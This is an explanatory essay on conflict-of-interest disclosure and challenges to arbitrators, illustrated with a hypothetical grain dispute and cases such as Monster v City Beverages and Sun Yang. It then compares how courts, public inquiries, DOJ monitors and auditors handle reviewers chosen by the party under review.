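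Only California routinely requires an arbitrator to disclose the results of earlier cases, including who won and how much money the arbitrator awarded. But the state's most detailed disclosure rules cover only neutral arbitrators, and its definition of that term excludes an arbitrator whom one party names for itself, even though that selection raises the most obvious questions. The IBA, by contrast, applies the same standards to chairs, sole arbitrators and party appointees, and extends the duty of impartiality to tribunal secretaries and assistants.

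### Ties that run through the institution

An arbitrator can profit from the business a party brings without dealing with that party directly. *Monster Energy v City Beverages* (2019) began when the drinks company Monster ended a distribution agreement with City Beverages, which sold its products in Washington state. The agreement sent disputes to JAMS, a private American company that supplies arbitrators and administers cases. The parties chose a retired judge, John Kennedy, from a JAMS list, and he ruled for Monster.

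Kennedy disclosed an earlier arbitration in which he had ruled against Monster. He also stated that he, like every JAMS arbitrator, had an economic interest in JAMS's overall success. He did not say that he co-owned JAMS and had a right to a share of its profits. JAMS had administered 97 arbitrations for Monster in the previous five years.

The Ninth Circuit set the award aside by two votes to one. It held that arbitrators must disclose any ownership interest in the institution they work through, and that institution's business with the parties if it is more than trivial. City Beverages needed both facts to see that Kennedy had a financial interest in Monster's business with JAMS, because he had a claim on the company's profits and Monster had used it for 97 cases. His general statement made his position look the same as that of arbitrators who owned no share of JAMS.

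The dissenting judge, Michelle Friedland, pointed out that arbitrators without shares also have reason to keep a frequent customer happy, because they depend on the institution for work. She doubted that City Beverages would have learned much more from knowing about the ownership, and she worried that losing parties would now challenge many old awards. Her first point is persuasive, but it shows that the majority's rule is too narrow, because City Beverages could have used the number of Monster's cases whether or not Kennedy owned part of JAMS. The majority also did not find that Kennedy had favoured Monster, so the case is not evidence of how much a share of the profits affects decisions.

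Since 2003, California law has required private arbitration companies to publish data on the consumer cases they administer, a category that includes many employment disputes. The companies must cover the preceding five years, update the data at least every quarter and let the public search it online. Each entry names the business but not the consumer. It gives the type of dispute, who won, the amounts claimed and awarded, how often the business has used the company before, the arbitrator's name and fee, and how the parties shared that fee.

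A customer in dispute with a bank can therefore look up how often the bank has appeared before a proposed arbitrator and how those cases ended, without relying on the arbitrator's memory or waiting for a letter. Journalists and researchers, who are not parties and would have no right to see an arbitrator's disclosure, can use the same data. The main gap is that the law does not cover disputes between businesses, so City Beverages would not have found Monster's commercial cases in the data.

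### Keeping the disclosure up to date

The surveyor's duty to disclose continues after her first letter. If a shipping line she inspects for buys the merchant eight months into the case, she must report it. Some arbitrators try to avoid this duty by asking the parties to accept any later conflict in advance. The IBA takes no general position on whether such waivers are valid, but it still requires arbitrators to disclose a conflict when it arises. It also considers the stage of the case irrelevant to whether a fact must be disclosed, so the surveyor may not stay silent because the hearing is nearly over.

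Under the IBA standards, the duty ends when the proceedings do, usually with the final award and any corrections to it. It does not continue while the loser challenges the award in court. If a court sends the case back to the same tribunal, the arbitrators must check for conflicts and disclose again. The surveyor could therefore accept well-paid work from the merchant the week after her duties end, and the IBA's disclosure rules would not require her to tell the shipowner. The UNCITRAL code goes further in investment cases. For three years, a former arbitrator may not act as a lawyer or expert witness in another such case involving the same party, unless the parties agree. The code does not bar a new appointment as arbitrator, which is the future work a repeat player can most easily offer.

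A new lawyer can create a tie that did not exist when the arbitrator accepted the appointment. If the merchant hires the surveyor's sister as counsel mid-case, the shipowner may have to choose between accepting the conflict and losing the arbitrator. In its June 2026 note on the conduct of cases, ICC (2026) asks parties not to bring in a representative whose relationship with an arbitrator could compromise that arbitrator's independence. If they do, the tribunal may exclude the representative after hearing the parties. It has to consider, among other things, whether the party could still present its case properly and how late the change came. This stops a party from removing an arbitrator it dislikes by hiring one of her relatives.

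### When the tie is itself confidential

Suppose the surveyor is also hearing a private dispute between the merchant and a bank. The shipowner would want to know, but the bank chose arbitration partly to keep the dispute quiet. According to Hill Dickinson's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026*, the new ICC rules expressly require the tribunal to keep all matters relating to the arbitration confidential, unless the parties agree otherwise or the applicable law requires disclosure.

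The surveyor can often disclose part of the information. UNCITRAL suggests that an arbitrator redact some details, give the parties' region, the industry and the rules that apply, and state that confidentiality prevents her from saying more. But these suggestions mainly suit a list of past cases. If the surveyor said she was hearing "a commodities dispute in northern Europe", the shipowner would not learn the one fact it needs, that the merchant is a party.

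In Halliburton's case, the UK Supreme Court said that an arbitrator needs consent to disclose confidential information from the people owed confidentiality, but it was willing to infer limited consent from the usual practice in a field. In insurance arbitrations like Halliburton's, an arbitrator may reveal that another arbitration exists and which party the two cases have in common, unless the parties to the other case have agreed otherwise. Revealing more requires express consent. By the same reasoning, the surveyor could tell the shipowner about the merchant's other case, without naming the bank or describing its claim, if practice in the grain trade supports inferring consent.

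An arbitrator who cannot disclose enough must turn the appointment down, but the IBA and UNCITRAL differ on how much is enough. If she concludes that she should disclose something but is not allowed to, the IBA standards require her to decline or resign. UNCITRAL lets her serve after a partial disclosure, and requires her to step aside only if the facts she withholds are themselves likely to give rise to justifiable doubts.

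UNCITRAL's rule keeps more arbitrators available, which matters in investment disputes, where the minimum list is long and many arbitrators have confidential cases to report. But the arbitrator alone judges whether the withheld facts matter, and she has a fee at stake. Nobody else can check her judgment without seeing the facts. The IBA's rule leaves less to her judgment, although she still decides whether the facts call for disclosure.

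### What the parties have to find out

The merchant knows about the silo contract even if the surveyor does not. The IBA therefore requires each party to look for its own ties to the arbitrators and report them without being asked. These include ties through companies in the same group, anyone who controls the party, and anyone with a direct economic interest in the award, such as a funder. Each party must also identify its lawyers and say whether any of them has a relationship with an arbitrator, including membership of the same barristers' chambers.

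The new ICC rules require both sides, when they file their first documents, to give the secretariat a list of people and entities that the arbitrators should consider, with reasons for including each. Pinsent Masons' *Tribunal focused changes in the ICC 2026 Rules* adds that a short description of each name's relevance is enough. The secretariat sends these names to prospective arbitrators before they make their disclosures, but ICC says the arbitrators remain responsible for what they disclose. If the parties leave out signatories of the arbitration agreement or affiliates mentioned in the case papers, the secretariat may add them. If one side refuses to take part, the secretariat tries to identify the relevant entities itself.

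Such lists should help prevent the mistake in *Schmitz*, where the arbitrator searched for the brokerage but forgot to search for its parent. They will not do much to stop a party from hiding a tie, since a company that leaves an obscure subsidiary off its list may also keep it out of the case papers.

A party must also look into the arbitrators the other side has chosen. Under the IBA guidelines, the shipowner counts as knowing whatever a reasonable enquiry would have revealed, so it may lose the right to object to a tie it never looked for. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Revised IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest* (2024) finds a similar standard in the decisions of the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court.

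That court set a limit on the duty in the case of the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang. In February 2020, a sports tribunal had banned him for eight years. The tribunal's chair, the former Italian foreign minister Franco Frattini, had posted tweets in 2018 and 2019 that insulted Chinese people while condemning the slaughter of dogs for meat. Sun's lawyers learned of the tweets only after the award. The court annulled the award in December 2020, holding that Sun had not lost his right to object. It reasoned that parties have to do some research, but could not be expected to search through years of an arbitrator's social media posts.

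## How is an arbitrator challenged, and how often does a challenge succeed?

Sun Yang's lawyers learned of the tweets only after he had lost. A party that learns of a tie during the case has to act quickly, because its time limit for objecting usually starts on the day it finds out. Only a party can bring a challenge, so an insurer that will pay the award or a journalist who uncovers a tie can only pass the information on.

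### From objection to replacement

Suppose the shipowner hears halfway through the grain dispute that the surveyor's firm inspects the merchant's silos. Under the Model Law's default procedure, the shipowner has fifteen days to send the tribunal its written reasons for challenging her. The surveyor may then resign, or the merchant may agree to the challenge. If neither happens, the tribunal, normally including the surveyor, rules on the challenge. If the tribunal rejects it, the shipowner has thirty days to ask a court to decide, and the court's decision is final.

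Arbitral institutions usually decide challenges themselves instead of leaving them to the tribunal. Under the rules of ICC (2021), a party sends a written statement to the secretariat within thirty days, and the ICC Court decides. The Court is a body of 191 members that supervises the ICC's cases, not a court of law. According to the website International Arbitration, parties have only seven days in the highly expedited procedure that the ICC introduced in 2026.

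At ICSID, the other two arbitrators decide a challenge to a member of their tribunal. If they disagree, or if the challenge concerns most of the tribunal, the decision passes to the chairman of ICSID's administrative council, the president of the World Bank. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Will Proposed ICSID Arbitration Rule 23 Put an End to Legitimacy Concerns* (2019) traces much of the distrust of ICSID challenges to the role of the other two arbitrators. They are judging a colleague with whom they may have to sit for years, and they could face a similar challenge themselves.

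American federal law has no general procedure for removing an arbitrator during a case. In *Aviall v Ryder* (1997), a company objected to the arbitrator named in its contract, the accounting firm that audited its opponent. The Second Circuit refused to intervene before the award because the company had known about the audit work when it signed.

| Rules | Time limit for objecting | Who decides | The case in the meantime |
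|---|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL Model Law | 15 days | The tribunal, then a court | The tribunal may continue and issue an award |
| UNCITRAL arbitration rules | 15 days, then 30 days from the notice of challenge to seek a ruling | The appointing authority | No automatic pause |
| ICC rules, 2021 | 30 days | The ICC Court | No automatic pause |
| ICSID rules, 2022 | 21 days | The other arbitrators or the chairman | Stops unless the parties agree to continue |
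| English Arbitration Act | Promptly | The High Court, after any procedure the institution offers | The tribunal may continue and issue an award |
| US Federal Arbitration Act | Three months after the award | A court | The case is already over |

If the surveyor resigns or is removed by a successful challenge, the merchant normally names her successor, because most rules repeat the original method of appointment. This could tempt a party to have its own appointee resign when the case is going badly. To prevent that, ICSID's founding convention has ICSID's chairman pick the replacement if a party's appointee resigns without the consent of the other arbitrators. The new tribunal may have to repeat hearings, so even a justified challenge can be expensive for everyone if it comes late.

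### What the challenger has to show

Under UNCITRAL's rules, a party can challenge an arbitrator if circumstances give rise to "justifiable doubts" about the arbitrator's impartiality or independence. England's Arbitration Act uses the same phrase but applies it only to impartiality, and the courts ask whether a fair-minded observer would have such doubts.

It matters whether doubts about an arbitrator are judged from the party's viewpoint or an outside observer's, because a party that expects to lose may doubt almost anyone. The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), a private institution, once upheld a challenge over arbitrators' links with a law firm. Erdem & Erdem's *LCIA Challenge Decisions 2012-2017* reports that the result would have been the same from either viewpoint. The choice probably matters only when a weak tie would worry the party but not an observer.

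ICSID's convention has the most demanding wording, requiring a "manifest lack" of the qualities an arbitrator needs. Decision-makers have read this in two ways. In the first challenge, *Amco Asia v Indonesia* (1982), Indonesia objected that the investors' appointee had given tax advice to the man who controlled the investors. The other two arbitrators demanded strict proof and rejected the challenge. In a 2001 decision involving the water company Vivendi, the arbitrators asked instead whether the facts raised reasonable doubts, but they also rejected the challenge.

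The looser reading has since become more common. Reed Smith's *Challenges to Arbitrators* finds that decision-makers now ask how a third party would reasonably evaluate the evidence, and that an appearance of bias is enough to disqualify an arbitrator. The chairman took this approach in *Blue Bank v Venezuela* in November 2013, when he removed an arbitrator who was a partner in a law firm whose other offices were suing Venezuela on behalf of a different investor.

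The decisions listed in ICSID's *Decisions on Disqualification* suggest that the change had a limited effect on results. Only one challenge had succeeded before *Blue Bank*. Two more succeeded in about the next four months, but the following 66 that ICSID records as upheld or declined all failed before one succeeded in December 2022. The outcomes alone don't show whether most of those challenges were weak or "manifest" still discouraged decision-makers from removing anyone.

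American courts apply the "evident partiality" test only when deciding whether to set aside an award. By then the parties have paid for the whole case, which gives courts a reason to demand more from a challenger than they might at the start. The Second Circuit's version of the test is harder to meet than the Ninth Circuit's.

### Does failing to disclose count by itself?

Neither the IBA nor the English courts treat an arbitrator's failure to disclose as enough for removal by itself. In England it still counts against the arbitrator, and how much depends partly on trade practice. In the recent maritime case *V v K*, the arbitrator had not disclosed that the defendant's solicitors had previously appointed him for other clients in unrelated disputes. According to EGA Legal's *V & Anor v K* (2025), the court found no real possibility of bias and accepted that his non-disclosure was consistent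 with standard practice among London maritime arbitrators.

ICSID's test also depends on whether the circumstances as a whole, including the failure to disclose, show that the arbitrator manifestly lacks independent judgment. Nondisclosure matters most in American courts. In *Commonwealth Coatings*, an undisclosed business relationship was enough to undo the award, though lower courts generally ignore trivial omissions.

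Automatic removal for nondisclosure would be simpler, but it would let a losing party escape an award by finding some minor contact that the arbitrator forgot. Ignoring nondisclosure altogether would be worse, because an arbitrator with an awkward tie might lose the appointment by disclosing it and so would do better to keep quiet.

### Losing the right to object

The IBA gives a party thirty days to object, counted from a disclosure or from the day the party otherwise learns of the facts. A party counts as knowing whatever a reasonable enquiry would have revealed, so the thirty days can expire before it actually knows the facts.

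Suppose the surveyor's firm announced the silo contract on its website in March, and the shipowner read about it in September. If a reasonable shipowner would have checked the website in March, the objection is five months late. The surveyor had a duty to look for the contract and disclose it, and also failed to look, but only the shipowner loses a right. This outcome is hard to defend when the arbitrator could have found the tie more easily than the party. It makes more sense when the information was public and the party knew about it but waited to see the result before objecting.

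Courts differ on how much research they expect a party to do on an arbitrator. In a 2019 dispute between a Qatari car dealer and a Volkswagen company, cited by the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, France's Court of Cassation expected parties to check easily accessible public information before the arbitration began, but not to keep searching once it was under way. Under English law, the test is whether the party could have discovered the grounds for its objection with reasonable diligence. In *Goldman Sachs v Athena Venture Partners* (2015), the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected a complaint about an arbitrator's professional record because the losing investor could have researched it before the award.

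Delay in objecting does not cure a conflict on the IBA's Red List, but it can defeat a complaint about repeat appointments. In *Burlington v Ecuador*, Ecuador objected that the investor's law firm had often appointed the arbitrator Francisco Orrego Vicuña. ICSID's chairman ruled in December 2013 that Ecuador had raised this too late. But he removed Orrego Vicuña anyway, because the arbitrator had questioned the ethics of Ecuador's lawyers when answering the challenge.

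### How many challenges succeed

Very few challenges succeed at any of the three institutions. The ICC received 38 challenges in 29 cases during 2025 and accepted two (5%) (ICC, 2026). Clifford Chance's *LCIA publishes third set of arbitrator challenge decisions* (2024) reports that parties filed 39 challenges at the LCIA between 2017 and 2022, of which two (about 5%) succeeded. ICSID's list of 128 decisions from 1982 to February 2026 includes eight (6%) that upheld a challenge. All eight challenges decided in 2025 failed, but one succeeded in February 2026.

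The LCIA figures are the latest it has released. It left out later decisions because they might relate to cases that were still running. For the years covered, CIS Arbitration Forum (2026) reports 32 challenges in 1,864 cases under the LCIA's own rules, or 1.7%, and the LCIA upheld one of them. The other seven challenges arose in cases under UNCITRAL's rules, where one succeeded, five failed and one lapsed because nobody paid the advance on costs. With only one success in each group, the difference in success rates means little.

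ICSID's success rate is no lower than the others', which is surprising given its stricter wording. Parties who know that ICSID rarely removes anyone for a modest tie may save their money for stronger cases, which could keep the success rate the same despite the stricter standard. The institutions also count challenges differently. ICSID lists only those that reached a decision, while the LCIA's 39 include six that ended without one, some because the arbitrator resigned.

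The official success rate for ICSID challenges, 6%, understates how effective they are because it leaves out resignations. In about a quarter of challenges, the arbitrator has stepped down before a ruling. As a rough estimate, if that share applied to the whole period, the 128 decisions would have come from roughly 170 challenges, and the arbitrator would have left in about 50 of them, or close to 30%.

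In 2025, the ICC replaced 35 arbitrators who resigned and one who was successfully challenged. It does not break down the reasons for the resignations, which could include an objection, illness or a new job. The ICC's 38 challenges exclude objections that parties raised before an arbitrator's appointment was final. The ICC can decline to confirm an arbitrator at that stage, but it publishes no success rate for these objections.

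About 41% of the arbitrators who took up ICC appointments in 2025 had made a disclosure beforehand, up from 31% in 2020. That is roughly 570 of the year's 1,386 appointments, compared with 38 challenges. These figures should reassure arbitrators who fear that disclosing will lose them work, but they don't show that disclosing is free of risk, because they leave out candidates whom the parties or the ICC turned away after a disclosure.

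Outsiders can check the reasoning behind some of these decisions. The LCIA has published 24 decisions from 2017 to 2022 in full, with light redactions. It had earlier released summaries of 60 decisions from 1996 to 2017. *Arbitrator challenges* (Scogings, Roos and Clifford, 2018) found a robust and consistent approach in those summaries and English court rulings. The ICC gives reasons only to parties that ask for them before the decision, and did so for 11 challenges in 2025.

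### Challenges as a delaying tactic

Many arbitration lawyers complain that parties challenge arbitrators to gain time. A state facing a large award benefits from delay, and at ICSID a challenge stops the case unless both sides agree to continue. ICSID lists eight failed challenges in *ConocoPhillips v Venezuela*, an oil company's claim over expropriated projects. Six were decided between February 2012 and July 2016, and two during later proceedings to annul the award. In another Venezuelan case, over glass factories, four challenges failed in two years.

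Repeated failed challenges suggest bad faith but do not prove it, because new facts can emerge during a long case and a party may sincerely believe in a weak objection. The LCIA's published decisions are also inconclusive. Respondents, who usually have more to gain from delay, brought 15 of the 24 challenges. If claimants and respondents were equally likely to bring each one, a split at least that uneven would still occur about three times in ten.

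Kennedys' *The LCIA publishes a new batch of decisions on challenges to arbitrators* suggests that some parties bring challenges strategically, with little hope of winning. Mondaq's *LCIA releases arbitration challenge decisions* describes parties who dislike a ruling and attack the arbitrator's impartiality as a substitute for an appeal. Such challenges rarely succeed. The LCIA hopes that publishing its decisions will discourage frivolous challenges, since lawyers can see which arguments have failed.

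A hopeless challenge can still succeed if the arbitrator resigns to avoid conflict. Arbitrators widely accept that a colleague may resign without admitting that the complaint was justified. Resigning spares the parties an argument over the challenge, but it also rewards the party that made it. England has removed one reason for arbitrators to resign under pressure. Kingsley Napley (2026) explains that under the 2025 Act, arbitrators are immune from liability if they resign or a court removes them, unless the resignation was unreasonable or they acted in bad faith.

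The Model Law and English law let the tribunal continue while a challenge is pending. This addresses delay more directly than making removal harder, which would defeat honest challenges along with dishonest ones. If the challenge succeeds, the parties may have to repeat several months of work. Only about 5% of challenges succeed, so that risk is usually worth taking, though less so when the evidence against the arbitrator is strong or the main hearing is about to begin.

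Some late challenges are also the arbitrator's fault. If Bingham had disclosed more at the start, Cofely could have objected before paying for much of the arbitration.

### Three appointments in four years

Suppose the merchant names the surveyor as its arbitrator in October 2026. It has appointed her three times in the past four years, in November 2022, May 2024 and August 2025, and those cases brought in a fifth of her fees as an arbitrator. In her disclosure letter, she mentions the 2024 and 2025 appointments but forgets the one from 2022 and says nothing about fees. The shipowner does not object. In March 2027, a broker tells the shipowner about the 2022 case. The shipowner asks the surveyor about it, and she apologises and sends the missing figures within a week.

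The two appointments she disclosed fall within the three-year look-back period in the IBA's guidelines, and the one she forgot falls outside it, so her letter satisfied the entry on repeat appointments. But the IBA warns that older repeat appointments may also need disclosing. Three appointments in four years suggest a pattern, so she should have resolved the doubt by disclosing them all. The IBA also bars people who regularly advise a party and earn significant income from that advice, even if everyone consents. Her fees for sitting as an arbitrator do not trigger this bar because they were not for advice.

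The shipowner lost its right to object to the 2024 and 2025 appointments thirty days after the arbitrator's letter. It can still object to the 2022 appointment and the fees, unless a reasonable enquiry would have uncovered them earlier. The merchant could argue that the shipowner should have asked in October how much of her work came from the merchant, and a careful party would have done so.

If the parties had chosen UNCITRAL's arbitration rules, the shipowner would have fifteen days after learning the new facts to challenge the arbitrator. These rules probably give it the best chance of removing her before the award, because it can challenge her independence as well as her impartiality, and receiving a fifth of her fees from the merchant is a substantial financial tie. The appointing authority could reasonably decide either way. It would want to know whether the merchant's share of her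 fees was growing and whether she had plenty of other work.

An English court would probably leave her in place. She should have disclosed more, but the case against her is weaker than the one against Bingham because she has had three appointments rather than 25 and answered questions promptly. If she had called the shipowner's questions an insult, the observer might see a real possibility of bias, even with the same numbers.

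ICSID would not hear a dispute over spoiled grain, so applying its test means changing the merchant into a foreign investor suing a state over a port. The state would have 21 days to challenge the surveyor, and the case would stop while the other two arbitrators decided. Stern kept her seat after four appointments by Venezuela, largely because she did not depend on them. The surveyor's fees give the state a better argument about dependence than Stern's challenger had, but her omission looks like an honest mistake, and past decisions suggest that the challenge would fail.

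In the United States, the shipowner would normally have to wait for the award before going to court. If it lost, it could argue in the Ninth Circuit that the undisclosed case and fees created a reasonable impression of partiality, and it might well succeed. The same argument would be less likely to succeed in the Second Circuit, partly because that court holds party-appointed arbitrators to a looser standard. In either court, the shipowner should have objected in writing in March 2027, because it would probably have waived the complaint if it had said nothing until it lost.

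The result could also have been different if she had disclosed the appointments from 2022 and 2024 but left out the one from August 2025. She would then have breached the IBA's entry on repeat appointments, and the shipowner would have had reason to think that the merchant's business with her had ended two years earlier. A decision-maker would also have found it harder to believe that she had forgotten a case from the previous year.

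## How do courts, inquiries, monitors and auditors handle reviewers chosen by the reviewed party?

In the grain dispute, the shipowner had a reason to look into the surveyor's ties and a right to object to them. When a board, a minister or a company picks its own reviewers, there may be no one with the same reason and right. Legislatures, courts and regulators have found other ways to test such reviewers, and most of these methods still let the party under review play a large part in choosing them.

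### A judge whom one side helped to elect

Litigants do not normally choose judges, so the older American cases on biased judges mostly concern money. The US Supreme Court discussed two of them in *Caperton*. In one, a village mayor who tried alcohol offences received extra pay only when he convicted someone. In the other, the fines a mayor imposed went into the village's general fund. He gained nothing personally, but the court still thought his responsibility for the village's finances might tempt him to convict. The same reasoning would cover a reviewer whose firm profits from a client even if the reviewer does not.

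Brent Benjamin had no stake of either kind in Massey's appeal, so the court asked how much Massey's chairman had influenced his election. It compared the chairman's spending with everyone else's and considered its apparent effect on the result. It also gave weight to the timing, because the jury had already found against Massey and anyone could foresee that the winner of the election would hear the appeal. Hugh Caperton, the coal producer who had won the verdict, did not have to prove that the money decided the election or that the chairman and Benjamin had struck a bargain.

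As the objecting party, Caperton still had to show a serious risk of bias. The chairman had reported his spending in state campaign filings, which helped Caperton show it. If the chairman had instead privately recommended Benjamin to a governor who appointed judges, Caperton might have had no figures to compare.

Benjamin ruled on the requests for his own removal. He found no objective information showing that he was biased, and he dismissed as unreliable a poll in which over 67% of West Virginians doubted that he would be fair. Two of his colleagues did step aside, one after photographs surfaced of him on holiday with Massey's chairman, and the other after publicly criticising the chairman's role in the election. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, picked both replacements. One voted for Massey and the other against, so there is no sign that he chose them to favour Massey, but a judge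 whose independence was in dispute should not have chosen other judges for the case.

### Directors who investigate their own board

American company law offers a closer parallel to a one-sided panel. Shareholders who believe that directors have harmed a company can sue them on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to pursue the claim, but directors can hardly make that decision about a claim against themselves. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, allows the board to hand the decision to a special litigation committee of one or more directors, who investigate the claim and may ask the court to end it.

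The leading case is *Zapata v Maldonado* (1981). According to Casebriefs' *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado*, every member of Zapata's board was a defendant when the suit began. Four years later, after some members had changed, the board appointed two new directors to investigate. Delaware's Supreme Court let such a committee end a lawsuit only if the company proved that the committee was independent, had acted in good faith and had investigated reasonably. Even then, the judge may decide that ending the case would not serve the company.

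The software company Oracle failed this test in 2003. Shareholders accused four of its directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares in January 2001 while knowing that the quarter's results would disappoint. Ellison's sales raised about $894 million. The board asked two other directors to investigate, both Stanford professors who had joined the board after the sales. Their lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and their 1,110-page report recommended dropping the claims.

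The report disclosed that one of the accused directors taught at Stanford. It also mentioned that another, Donald Lucas, had donated to the university, including $50,000 to its law school after one of the investigators, Joseph Grundfest, gave a speech at his request. The shareholders' lawyers then used their right to documents and testimony, and learned a good deal more:

- Lucas had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money, and he chaired a family foundation that had given it another $11.7 million.
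- A research institute at Stanford where Grundfest was a senior fellow had a conference centre named after Lucas, who also chaired its advisory board.
- Ellison's medical foundation had paid or promised Stanford nearly $10 million.
- The accused professor had taught Grundfest in the 1970s.

In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, Strine (2003) refused to end the case. He accepted that both members of the investigating committee had tenure, did not raise funds for the university and had no reason to fear for their income. But he thought that accusing a fellow director of insider trading was already hard, and these two would also have to accuse a fellow professor and two of the university's large donors. He ruled this way without finding that the committee was biased, because under *Zapata* it was enough that the company had failed to remove a reasonable doubt about the committee's impartiality.

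A committee that cannot prove its independence loses the power to end a lawsuit, but its findings may still be accurate, and this committee may have been right about the share sales. In 2004 Strine gave judgment for the defendants without a trial because the shareholders had too little evidence that the defendants had traded on inside information. Ellison settled a parallel case in California the next year by agreeing to give $100 million to charity, without admitting wrongdoing.

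Delaware's courts rarely refuse a committee's request, according to Dallum (2009). Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Under Zapata* reports that the state's highest court upheld a committee's independence in 2022. In *In re Carvana Co. Stockholders Litigation*, McCormick (2024) accepted two directors of a used-car company who had voted for the share sale they were investigating. One of them also ran car dealerships that had done some business with the company and its controlling family. She held that voting for a deal does not stop a director from judging it fairly later, and that the business ties did not look significant.

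The shareholders in the Carvana case also objected that the committee had hired one of two law firms suggested by management. McCormick called this "a bad argument" because the committee was free to choose any other firm. The objection deserves more weight than she gave it. The firm reviewed the documents and conducted much of the investigation, so managers had in practice shortlisted the people who would examine their conduct.

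Requiring the committee to prove its independence worked in *Oracle* because lawyers for the opposing shareholders could demand evidence. Without them, Strine would have had only the committee's own account of its ties.

### Ministers who appoint their own inquiry

In Britain, a minister can set up a public inquiry into events that cause public concern, including failures by the minister's own department. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the minister appoints every member of the panel, writes its terms of reference, and may amend those terms later. The minister has to consult the chair, whom the minister also appoints, about these decisions.

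Section 9 of the Act bars the minister from appointing anyone with a direct interest in the matter or a close association with an interested party, unless nobody could reasonably think that this affected the panel's impartiality. The official notes to the Act, *Constitution of Inquiry* (2005), explain that a direct interest means a particularly strong personal or professional concern with the events, and a close association means links to people, such as a tie to a witness. They add that the section does not keep experts off a panel.

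Candidates have to tell the minister about anything that might rule them out, and members must report any such interest or association they become aware of during the inquiry. Section 9 doesn't require anyone to tell Parliament, the victims or the public. The minister must announce the chair's name and the terms of reference to Parliament, but doesn't have to disclose the chair's ties.

A minister can remove a member over an interest or association unless the minister knew about it when appointing them. This resembles waiver in arbitration, but an arbitrating party gives up only its own right to object. A minister who knew of the interest can no longer remove the member on that ground, even on behalf of others, such as bereaved families who never saw the disclosure. The families can ask a court to review the appointment, but the Act gives them only fourteen days after learning of the appointment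 to do so. They would also have to show that the minister acted unlawfully, which is harder than showing that someone else would have been a better choice.

Publicity sometimes leads a panel member to resign where the Act gives outsiders little help. In January 2020 Benita Mehra, an engineer, resigned from the panel investigating the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London. The press had reported that an engineering society she had led had received a grant from a foundation linked to the maker of the tower's cladding, and survivors had objected.

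In *When Things Go Wrong*, the law reform charity JUSTICE compares the appointment of chairs to the old "tap on the shoulder" by which British judges got their jobs. It points out that the Act requires ministers to consult others about an appointment only when they want a serving judge, and sets no criteria for individual members beyond impartiality.

The chair of a statutory inquiry has powers that a company's hired investigators lack. The chair can order witnesses to attend and organisations to hand over documents, and must take reasonable steps to let the public follow the hearings and see the evidence. The minister may restrict that access or close the inquiry early, but must give Parliament reasons for closing it early. The chair's powers reduce the appointing side's control over evidence, which careful selection of members cannot do.

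### Monitors whom the company proposes

A company that settles a criminal case with the US Justice Department may have to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks whether it is fixing the weaknesses that allowed the crime. The company proposes candidates and pays the monitor, and the department decides which candidate to accept.

The current procedure is based on one the department adopted in 2008, after a controversy over its own choices. Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, had picked the firm of John Ashcroft, who had been his boss as attorney general, for a monitorship worth at least $28 million. The rules therefore have to guard against favouritism by the government as well as by the company.

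*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out the selection process that the department's Criminal Division now uses. The company proposes three to five candidates and identifies its first choice. Each candidate certifies that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no interest in it or relationship with it, its affiliates or its staff. The company certifies that it will not employ the monitor or become affiliated with them for at least two years after the monitorship ends.

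Prosecutors then interview the candidates and recommend one to a standing committee that includes an ethics official. If the committee agrees, the recommendation goes to the division head, who may disagree with it but cannot choose or veto a monitor alone. The deputy attorney general's office gives final approval. The prosecutors must certify that they have no conflicts of interest themselves. At several stages officials can reject a candidate and ask for other names, and if the company stalls, prosecutors can suggest candidates themselves.

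Victims and employees have no role in this process. Galeotti's memorandum is internal guidance that gives nobody an enforceable right, so a worker who knew that a candidate had once advised the company could only write to the prosecutors, who would not have to act. The process has no formal burden of proof, but a candidate who cannot satisfy the officials will not be appointed.

The memorandum also gives the company more ways to restrain the monitor. It requires a cap on hourly rates and a budget that both the department and the company receive, and it calls for all three parties to meet at least twice a year. These rules address a fair complaint, since monitors have a financial reason to find more work. But they mean that a monitor must regularly explain planned spending to the company under review, although only the department can approve that spending.

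Fewer companies now face this procedure. The department announced in March 2026 that it would not require monitors for companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) describes existing monitorships that the department ended early. Under Galeotti's memorandum, prosecutors also consider whether outside consultants the company hired voluntarily make a monitor unnecessary. A company may therefore avoid a government-approved monitor by hiring a consultant whom the government has not approved and who is not subject to the two-year bans on ties.

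### Auditors whom the client pays

Investors rely on a company's accounts, and the company pays the auditors who check them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which rewrote the rules for auditors of American public companies.

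Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of directors who are independent of management hires, pays and oversees the audit firm. The firm may not provide the client with certain other services, such as bookkeeping, financial system design and asset valuation. The partner in charge and the partner who reviews the work must leave the audit after five years, and regulations keep them off it for the next five. The firm must also give up the audit if someone who worked on it becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year.

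American audit standards require an audit firm to write to the company's audit committee before first accepting the work, and at least once a year afterwards. The letter must describe every relationship with the company or its senior financial staff that might reasonably bear on the firm's independence, and the firm must discuss the possible effects with the committee. An arbitrator must disclose new ties as they arise, but no rule requires her to search for them again on a fixed date. A yearly deadline should catch ties that built up slowly or that nobody thought worth mentioning at the time.

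Investors do not receive this letter, but they see how much the company paid the firm for audit, tax and other work. Many companies also let shareholders vote on the choice of auditor, although American law does not require it. If a company changes auditors, it must publicly report any serious disagreements with the old firm during the previous two years. The old firm then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Because a dismissed auditor can contradict the client in public, dismissal is a less attractive way to silence one.

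American rules require audit firms to rotate partners but don't require companies to change firms, so one firm can keep the same client for decades. A new partner may hesitate to risk losing an account that colleagues have held for thirty years. The European Union requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, though member states may allow up to twenty if the company puts the audit out to tender. More frequent changes would further weaken the relationship between firm and client, but each new firm starts out knowing less about the business than its predecessor.

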